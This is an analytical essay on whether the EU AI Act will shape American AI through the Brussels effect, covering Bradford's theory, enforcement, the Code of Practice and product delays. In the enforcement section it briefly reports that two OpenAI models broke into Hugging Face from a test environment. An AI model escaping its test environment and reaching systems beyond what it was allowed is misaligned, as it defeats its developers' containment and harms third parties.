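# The Brussels effect: will the EU AI Act govern American AI without a US law?

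## Bradford's thesis and the AI Act's hold on American companies

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without a treaty or the consent of the countries the rules reach. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, set out the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and expanded it in a 2020 book of the same name. Many supporters of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, saw it as the next case. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act, it said the Act could set a global standard. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American, and the United States has no comparable federal statute, so the question is whether the Act will govern American AI anyway.

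People who think the AI Act will govern American AI draw opposite conclusions about a US law. Some hold that it becomes unnecessary, because if American companies follow the European rules everywhere, Americans get the protection without Congress acting. Others hold that it becomes inevitable, because companies that already bear the cost of the European rules will want their competitors at home to bear it too. Both conclusions have some basis in Bradford's theory.

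### The five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, names five conditions that must all hold for the Brussels effect to occur. The usual example of the effect is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

The first condition is market size, specifically a company's sales in Europe relative to what it could sell elsewhere. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers had a large business there and adapted. Google and Apple are in a similar position to the Korean carmakers on data protection, because they could hardly replace their European users.

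Besides a big market, the EU needs regulatory capacity, meaning expertise, staff and the power to punish companies, up to shutting them out of the market. Under the GDPR, for example, national data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The EU also has to want strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones as well, so a lenient European rule would have little effect on companies that already follow a stricter one elsewhere. The GDPR was much stricter than anything in US federal law.

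Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rule is "inelastic", meaning it cannot move away. Traders could avoid an EU tax on financial transactions by taking their business to another financial centre, but consumers stay where they live. The GDPR protects people who are in the EU, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its servers or head office.

Bradford writes that these four conditions "only ensure that the strict jurisdiction is able to regulate extraterritorially". For the rule to go global, a fifth condition, non-divisibility, must also hold, meaning that making separate EU and non-EU versions of a product is impossible or too expensive. Interviewed about the book in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory".

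Non-divisibility has several causes. The cause can be legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001. The American authorities had cleared the deal, but the companies had to abandon it worldwide because they could not merge in only some countries. The cause can also be economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product, since one production line costs less than two. With personal data the obstacle is mostly technical. Google had trouble separating its European data from the rest, and the GDPR's principle of "privacy by design" pushes companies to build one product to one standard. A company may also fear telling customers elsewhere that it protects Europeans better.

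The Brussels effect fails when a company can easily treat Europe separately. Film distributors use region codes to sell DVDs separately in different markets. An American employer follows European labour law for its staff in Europe and still offers shorter holidays at home. Bradford conceded in 2014 that technical obstacles to this separation can also diminish over time, because a company that has to apply a costly rule everywhere has a reason to invent a way of applying it only in Europe.

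### Obeying, extending and copying

Three things often go by the name "Brussels effect", and the argument about American law goes wrong when they run together.

If an American AI company writes a safety file because the Act requires one for a model it offers in Europe, that is extraterritorial reach, a law's application to firms based abroad, but not yet a Brussels effect. The de facto Brussels effect occurs if the European rule also leads the company to run the safety tests it runs for Europe on a model it sells only to Americans, when no American law requires them and it would not have run them otherwise. The de jure effect occurs if, for example, the California legislature copies the European requirement into state law.

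In *EU AI Act*, the privacy scholar Greenleaf defines the Brussels effect more broadly, counting extraterritorial application as one of four Brussels effects, alongside corporate adoption, copying by foreign legislatures and the adoption of EU standards in international agreements. This definition is defensible, but it makes the effect too easy to find, because any foreign company with European customers would count as evidence of it.

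The GDPR produced both effects in the narrower sense. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites Apple and Google, which applied its standards to their products worldwide, and two laws it inspired, California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. It is less clear how much the market contributed. Greenleaf regards foreign legislatures' copying of the GDPR as one of its most significant effects abroad, and a legislature can copy a law even if no local company has asked for it.

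Bradford's theory links companies' compliance with EU rules to domestic legislation. Exporters first adjust to the EU rule, then lobby their own government to impose it on domestic competitors that have been spared the expense. This mechanism would make a US law "inevitable". But Bradford also writes that the second step often never happens. American antitrust, privacy and food safety laws stayed as they were while much of global business followed EU rules, which is closer to a US law being "unnecessary". The 2021 interview adds reasons why governments copy EU laws: they are detailed, exist in many languages and spare a country with few skilled officials the work of drafting its own. Those reasons apply much more to developing countries than to the United States.

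### What the Act requires of an American company

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. An American recruitment firm that scores job applications for an employer in Munich, using AI software that runs only in Texas, therefore comes under the Act.

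For AI systems, the duties rise with the risk:

| Kind of system | Duties | In application from | Highest fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | Outright ban | February 2025; December 2026 for AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
| High-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and credit or inside certain regulated products | Risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | 3% or €15 million |
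| Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | Telling users that they face an AI; labels and machine-readable marks | August 2026, with four more months for marking by older systems | 3% or €15 million |
| Everything else, such as spam filters | Almost none | n/a | n/a |

General-purpose models have their own rules, which burden the large American developers most. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training content. A provider from outside the EU generally also needs a representative there.

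The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the flagship models of the big American labs exceed that threshold. Providers of models above the threshold have heavier duties. They must test each model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Fines on model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

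### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained four powers, according to the Yicai journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, or for giving a misleading answer, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then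 makes binding.

The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen counts more than 30 recipients. Most, however, were companies that had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

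Those two companies had become the obvious test. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, and more incidents involving AI agents followed. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He overstated the Act's reach when he also called it "fully enforced", because the high-risk duties were still more than a year away.

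In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Constantin (2026), relaying Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described this as an investigation by the AI Office and added that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches. Its reach seems open to dispute because the Act applies to a company through the EU market, and an agent that escapes from a test inside an American lab is not obviously a product on that market, even if it does damage in Europe.

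By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. The Commission has acted, but the measures it has made public against American model providers consist of questions to the companies.

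### The doubtful condition

Three of the five conditions look reasonably secure for AI. The EU market is large and rich, its consumers will not move elsewhere, and the Act is strict by American standards, even with some of its duties postponed. Regulatory capacity, a fourth condition, is weaker than the list of powers suggests. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For high-risk systems, much depends on national authorities, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as the contact point, which they were due to do the previous August. More money and time could improve this capacity.

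The main doubt is about non-divisibility, which probably holds for some of the Act's duties and not others. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and sells access to it everywhere. If European rules change how it tests that model or what data it trains on, the change is likely to reach Americans too. But a company can tell users in France that they are talking to a machine without telling users in Ohio. A file for the AI Office is even easier to confine to Europe, and it affects American users only if the work behind it changes the model.

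A company can also withhold a model from Europe or release it there later. If the Commission orders a model withdrawn under Article 93, the order covers only the EU market, and the company can keep selling the model in the United States. By contrast, the Commission's decision to block the General Electric merger ended the deal everywhere. Cornelißen advises European developers to plan for model versions or functions becoming unavailable in the EU, and cites US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 to show how quickly that can happen.

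In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum doubts this and points out that the book came out before the final Act and never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

Bradford's more recent work revisits the subject in light of the Trump administration. In May 2025 she testified to members of the European Parliament on the American response to EU digital regulation, and in August she published an essay in the *New York Times* titled "Trump Wants to Let A.I. Run Wild. This Might Stop Him". In November she spoke at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, on the Brussels effect "in a fragmenting world", and in February 2026 she joined a session on the Code of Practice at the AI summit in New Delhi. She also lists a paper in progress with Eileen Li, "Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit". In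 2014 she had treated exit as a minor matter because giving up the EU market was rarely an option for foreign companies that didn't want to adjust to EU standards.

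## The case that European rules will govern American AI

People who expect the AI Act to govern American AI think that making a separate product for Europe usually costs more than it saves. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the first full version of this argument in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, working from the European Commission's draft of the Act. They kept most of Bradford's framework, but because almost any product can be split at some price, they treated non-divisibility as a question of whether splitting the product is worth the cost.

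### One version or two

A company facing a new European rule first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it either sells the European version of its product everywhere or keeps a separate version for the rest of the world.

Suppose an American company earns $200 million a year in Europe before the cost of complying with the Act, which is $60 million. It stays in Europe because compliance costs less than it earns there. Selling the European version elsewhere would cost another $30 million, partly for extra staff to monitor the product and partly in lost sales to people who prefer the unrestricted version. Developing and maintaining a separate version for those customers would cost $80 million. Selling one version is cheaper, so the company applies the European rules worldwide, which is the de facto Brussels effect.

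Now suppose the company's engineers find a way to meet the rule with a filter only for European users. A second version then costs $10 million, so the company releases one for Europe and keeps the original elsewhere.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Splitting is expensive | Splitting is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| European profit before compliance | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of complying in Europe | 60 | 60 |
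| Cost of applying EU rules elsewhere | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of keeping a second version | 80 | 10 |
| Gain from staying with one version | 110 | 110 |
| Gain from staying with two versions | 60 | 130 |
| The company's choice | One version worldwide | Two versions |

The cost of complying in Europe is the same whether the company sells one version or two, so it doesn't affect which version Americans get, though it matters a great deal to whether the company stays in Europe. Cheap splitting can even keep a company there. If compliance cost $180 million, the company would lose $10 million by staying with one version and gain $10 million by staying with two.

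The $30 million can change as well. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that buyers outside Europe may take compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality, and that customers or employees may object if a company gives Americans a lower standard. If enough Americans preferred the European version, the company would sell it everywhere even if splitting were free. The dominance of a few large firms in the industry also helps, because a company loses less by adopting a costly rule worldwide if its rivals do the same. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. The GDPR had a more mixed result. They cite a 2019 Princeton thesis in which 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere.

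### Where an AI product splits

The cost of splitting an AI product into two versions depends on how early in development they diverge, or "fork". A developer collects data, trains a model on it, adjusts the model for particular uses (fine-tuning), tests it and builds an interface.

A change to the interface, such as a notice that the answers come from an AI, is cheap to confine to Europe because the company can look up a user's approximate location. Tesla similarly changed a finished product only in Europe when it reduced Autopilot's functions there through a software update to comply with revised rules on driver assistance. A rule about training data affects a much earlier stage of development. If the European version needs different data, the company may have to pay for a second training run instead of spreading the cost of one over all its customers.

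After the Act became law, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, predicted in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) that the large American developers would stay in the EU, though some smaller firms might leave, and that most would also comply at home. Many of the Act's duties concern what a developer does before or during training, so a company that wanted a non-compliant model for Americans might have to train a second one. It could save a little by dropping incident tracking and the cybersecurity standards outside Europe, but the Center doubted that the saving would justify running two processes.

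The Center made the same prediction about copyright, where the Act requires developers to respect rights holders' decisions to opt out of AI training. It thought American companies would respect these opt-outs outside Europe as well, since their deals with media companies suggested they were already preparing to spend more on training data. It concluded that without a federal AI policy, American companies would be "de facto regulated by the EU".

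The argument is strongest for duties that change the model itself, such as a rule on what data goes into it. Testing and documentation duties don't change the model, but they still apply to it. Once a company has evaluated a model for Europe and documented how it was trained, American customers who use the same model are covered by that work at no extra cost. To avoid those duties for Americans, the company would need a second model, which would make no sense just to save on tests and paperwork.

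But if the evaluation reveals a problem, the company may be able to fix it with a filter that runs only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung left open how often fine-tuning and filters can replace changes to the underlying model. The company could also release the model to Americans before it finishes the European evaluation. The Center regarded such delays as the only likely reason for separate products and called them a "tenuous incentive".

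For high-risk systems, Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast varies by industry:

- **Medical devices** are among the likeliest to follow EU rules worldwide. Manufacturers tend to sell one device globally, and a separate version could mean repeating the studies that prove it safe and effective.
- **Hiring software** is less certain. An international platform such as LinkedIn would find it costly to split its algorithms, but the traits of a good employee may differ between countries, which gives companies a reason to train separate systems anyway.
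- **Credit scoring** will probably stay regional, because national or regional companies usually do it under local rules.

A rule that applies early in development can also fail to spread. The draft Act would have required the data behind a high-risk system to reflect the place where people would use it. If that meant training on European data, companies would have to build a European system and would have less reason to sell it to Americans. Siegmann and Anderljung thought internal procedures such as risk management were more likely to spread, because a company pays most of the cost once, when it sets them up. These predictions remain untested because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

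The forecast about general-purpose models is easier to check. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific duties for them. The French presidency of the Council proposed some in May 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that if similar duties became law, a de facto effect was plausible for some of the large developers' models. The final Act contains duties for these models, and they now apply.

### What the Code of Practice asks, and who signed

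Most large American developers have chosen to meet these duties through the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out how to write a policy that complies with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with systemic risk.

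A company that signs the safety chapter has to write a Safety and Security Framework, follow it and keep it up to date. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the framework must describe how the company manages systemic risks, which the chapter requires the company to identify, assess and reduce throughout a model's life. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

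Some of the commitments concern the company more than any model. Commitment 8 (covered in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026) requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". It's hard to see how a company would have separate risk cultures for its European and American customers.

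In return, signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. It also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The first list of signatories to the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice had 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the American signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI described other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as "clearly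 over-reach".

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It had called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", TechInformed reported. The Act still applies to Meta, so Meta must show by other means that it complies, as must xAI on transparency and copyright.

### Whether the safety frameworks cover Americans

The signatures support the prediction that large American companies will stay in Europe. Whether those companies also apply the Code at home depends on their frameworks, and this is hard to establish from OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that a California law requires and the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the European Code, "for models covered" by the AI Act. If OpenAI sells the same flagship model in Europe and the United States, Americans use a model that has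 gone through the European process. The European part of the document would not apply to a model that OpenAI sold only to Americans, unless someone used its output in the EU.

This looks like the single worldwide process that Siegmann and Anderljung expected, but Europe may not have caused it. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for managing the gravest risks, since 2023, before the Act became law. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* says that signing the Code "reinforces" safety measures the company had already pioneered. When OpenAI published the 2026 document, it said that the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

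OpenAI has an interest in presenting its safety work as voluntary, but the dates broadly support its account. The Code may have changed details such as who approves a risk assessment or what a report must contain, but outsiders can't easily check. According to the open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on what the companies declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

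### Summaries of training data

European influence is easier to see in the duty to publish a summary of a model's training content, because the public can check whether companies have published one. The duty has applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

For months, the biggest developers ignored the duty to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although small open-source teams had. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI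 Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with another 46 models that apparently lacked one.

The timing suggests that the companies responded to European enforcement. But they did as little as they could, judging by the grades AIAL has given so far, on a scale from A+ to F:

| Company | Position on the Code | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
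| Amazon | Signed | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Anthropic | Signed | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Signed | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | Signed | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | Refused | C | D+ | 0 |

Signing the Code seems to be a poor predictor of whether a company meets this duty. Meta, which refused to sign, has published summaries that score about as well as Anthropic's, and AIAL lists no Meta model as missing one. The missing column needs some caution, since AIAL calls its list preliminary, companies with more models have more chances to miss a summary, and a model derived from another may not need its own. The low grades are harder to excuse, because the French developer Pleias scored A+ on both measures for one of its summaries.

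In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without naming the version, so nobody could tell which pages went into the model. No company named the websites it had crawled itself, though the Commission's template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

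Americans can read these summaries, which describe models they use, as easily as Europeans can. To that extent the European rule benefits them, whether or not the companies intended it. However, OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation, which suggests that it regards them as European paperwork. A summary also does not change how the company trains its next model unless someone acts on what it discloses.

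### Companies that cite the Act

A 2026 analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation covered 2,973 companies worldwide, not just AI developers. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and that 53% of those cited the Act. Of the companies citing it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, and American companies made up 35% of that group.

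By those percentages, about 386 companies had a framework, about 205 of them cited the Act, and about 96 of those were based outside the EU. Roughly 34 of the 96 were American, or about 1% of all the companies in the study.

The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based" but "visible, significant" and concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives. The American figures fit that description. A little over half of the American companies citing the Act, perhaps 18, were in information technology, the sector most likely to sell AI in Europe. One in five of the American IT companies in the study cited the Act.

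They are also the companies most likely to have duties in the EU. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it", but this wrongly infers a company's duties from where it is headquartered. The Act also binds American companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Some of the 34 may have no European business and follow the Act by choice, but the published percentages do not separate them from companies that cite the Act because it binds them.

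*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article based on the same data, argues that companies will go further and adopt the Act as their global benchmark, because separate governance systems for each market are complicated, risky and inefficient. That may be right, but citation counts cannot confirm it, because a company can cite the Act in a worldwide policy and still apply its requirements only in Europe.

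Citing the Act also does not mean complying with it. The Foundation's data come from public disclosures and company survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. But Thomson Reuters reports that across the whole dataset, only 12.4% of companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72% carry out no AI impact assessments. Most of those 72% are not yet breaking the Act, because its requirement that certain users of high-risk systems assess the effect on fundamental rights does not start until December 2027.

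## The case that they will not

Sceptics accept that the AI Act binds American companies in Europe but doubt that it will change the AI Americans use. A company can keep a product out of Europe or build a separate version for Europeans, and the EU has begun to postpone its rules.

### Keeping products out of Europe

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of downloadable models, but not in the EU. (A multimodal model works with images, audio and video as well as text.) Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its problem was with the GDPR, not the AI Act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Meta wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and said it had sent more than 2 billion notifications telling EU users how to opt out. But in June it had to pause training on EU data, and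 data protection authorities then sent it dozens of questions.

The UK's data protection law is almost identical to the EU's, yet Meta planned to launch the model there. A Meta representative said European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. If that is right, Meta was avoiding slow and uncertain enforcement more than strict rules. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Meta again left Europe out in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 models everywhere else.

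When a company withholds a model from Europe, Americans get the same model they would have got without European rules. But the company may also lose users outside Europe. European businesses could not build on the multimodal Llama, despite its open licence, and companies elsewhere risked being unable to sell products based on it in Europe. That makes a model less attractive to any developer with international customers.

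Apple blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. On 8 June 2026, the day it unveiled a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that Europeans would not get it on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple said that once Siri AI launched in the EU, it would have to give every rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. The Commission rejected Apple's offer to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could safely use the same features, and to phase it in over 18 months.

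Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. The two sides largely agree on what Apple proposed but disagree on whether to call it a gradual rollout or a head start.

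Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not settle the matter in a call on 30 June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*. Van Genabith (2026) reported in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that in October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case and saw Apple's decision as a way to pressure Brussels.

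The AI Act does not seem to be the obstacle. Apple said Europeans would get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, and the Act does not distinguish between an assistant on a laptop and the same assistant on a phone.

Many products that companies held back from Europe arrived there later. Jackson lists Meta's chatbots, which arrived 18 months after their American launch, and Apple Intelligence, an earlier set of AI features that Apple had also delayed because of the Digital Markets Act. In February 2025, OpenAI extended Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to the UK, Japan and other countries, but not to the EU. It added the EU about three weeks later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025).

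The European consumer organisation BEUC answers that Europeans are not missing out if a company cannot guarantee that its product respects the law. That may be a good defence of the rules in Europe, but it doesn't help Americans, who use the product while Europeans wait. When the company adapts the product, it can limit the changes to the European version.

### How often companies hold models back

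A company that withholds a product has an interest in blaming regulators, and the cases that make the news may not be typical. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) therefore collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Their mid-2026 study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, found that, relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

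The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. (The 68 appear to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26.) Data protection law was the main barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. It affected models for images, audio and live video more than text models. Another nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers worked from public sources, so some of these attributions probably rest on the companies' own explanations.

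They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or stopped any release. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them during that time.

On these numbers, American developers do not appear to be leaving Europe. The EU got 89% of the releases on time. It had to wait for the world's top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 Opus web app there 71 days late, and even then European developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays also became rarer. From January to May 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

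But a model's quick release in Europe is only weak evidence for a Brussels effect. A company might release the same model everywhere because it applies European rules everywhere, or because those rules do not require it to change the model. The study would also miss a Brussels effect if a developer held a model back worldwide until it had finished its European safety tests, because Americans would wait as long as Europeans.

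Since the study ended, Meta has launched Muse, an agent that can send emails and make purchases for its users. It became available in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and in the EU on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). The Commission had gained its enforcement powers in August, but the reason for the three-month gap is unclear. The UK, where the AI Act does not apply, did not get Muse until November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), so Meta may simply have been releasing it in stages.

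The American government has also kept models from Europeans. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered several models only to selected organisations, and US export controls later led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the Swiss software company Proton. The GovAI researchers think that national security concerns in Washington may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. The Brussels effect depends on companies complying to gain access to the EU market, so a company that cannot sell a model there anyway has less reason to follow the Act.

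### Building for Europe alone

A company can also stay in Europe and follow the European rules only for its users there, if a second version costs less than applying the rules everywhere. Meta did this with its assistant, Meta AI. The version it launched in Europe handled only text, and a spokesperson told The Verge that Meta had not trained it on data from its EU users (statement reproduced in The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*).

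The protection from rules on training data can also stop at the EU's border, even though training a second model is expensive. After Ireland's data protection authority took X to court, X agreed to stop using public posts by EU users to train its Grok model, according to Jackson. X could do this with a single model by leaving out the Europeans' posts, keeping the Americans' posts and selling the result everywhere. European law changed the model that Americans use without protecting Americans' own posts.

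Whether the EU's rules for high-risk systems reach American products depends largely on how local those products already are. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 analysis from the Brookings think tank, contrasts LinkedIn with custom-built hiring tools. LinkedIn's algorithms are hard to split by region, as Siegmann and Anderljung also thought, because the algorithms learn from a single international network of users.

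A company that builds custom hiring tools, by contrast, might make one model to screen French applications for a supermarket chain and another to screen English ones for a hospital in Ohio. The Act would cover the French model, and the company could skip most of the compliance work for the American one. It might keep automatic logs for both, because logging takes little extra work once someone has written the code. It would be less likely to pay for human oversight or careful data cleaning in Ohio if no law there required them.

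Some products fall in between. If a multinational uses the same staff-management software in Chicago and Milan, the vendor may make the whole product comply so that the customer can use it anywhere, or may charge more for European use.

Brookings expected a clearer effect on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and industrial machinery. But it expected foreign exporters and governments to influence the technical standards behind the Act, through international bodies that work closely with the European ones. American manufacturers may therefore follow worldwide standards they helped to write.

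Brookings also thought that most websites would tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot. But a company can just as easily show that notice only in Europe, and Brookings thought this might happen in phone apps, which often come in national versions already.

The final Act differs from the draft that Brookings analysed. Lawmakers added some kinds of insurance and emergency medical triage to the high-risk areas, and exempted systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. They banned most emotion recognition at work and in schools, where the draft had mainly required companies to tell people about it. They also required providers to put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text.

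A hiring tool made for one country is still local. The added rules for general-purpose models matter more, because the developer of a local tool may now build it on a model that an American company sells worldwide. Job applicants at the hospital in Ohio still wouldn't get the Act's protections, but the hospital might benefit from safety tests on the underlying model if its developer ran them because of the Act.

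### The postponement

Some EU governments were having doubts about the Act before most of it applied, and few other countries had copied it. In mid-2025 Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, asked whether light-touch American policy was pulling Europe towards weaker rules, a "Washington effect". Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules "confusing" without common standards and became the first EU leader to ask for a pause. A Czech deputy minister wanted to give companies more time, and Spain's digital minister supported streamlining the rules but not a full rollback.

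Bologa thought a delay of 12 to 24 months was most likely for both the high-risk duties and the rules on general-purpose models. She was right about the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline. Some articles from that summer wrongly give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties.

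The independent researcher Marco Perugini considers several causes in Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, and concludes that public sources cannot establish how much each contributed. The order of events does narrow it down a little:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two European standards bodies for technical standards |
| April 2025 | The original deadline passes without the standards |
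| 19 November 2025 | Reuters reports that the EU will delay the high-risk rules "after Big Tech pushback" |
| 24 November 2025 | Euronews reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick has tied tariff relief to reform of EU digital rules |
| April 2026 | Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, blames the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in US–EU cooperation on AI |
| 16 June 2026 | The European Parliament approves the Omnibus |
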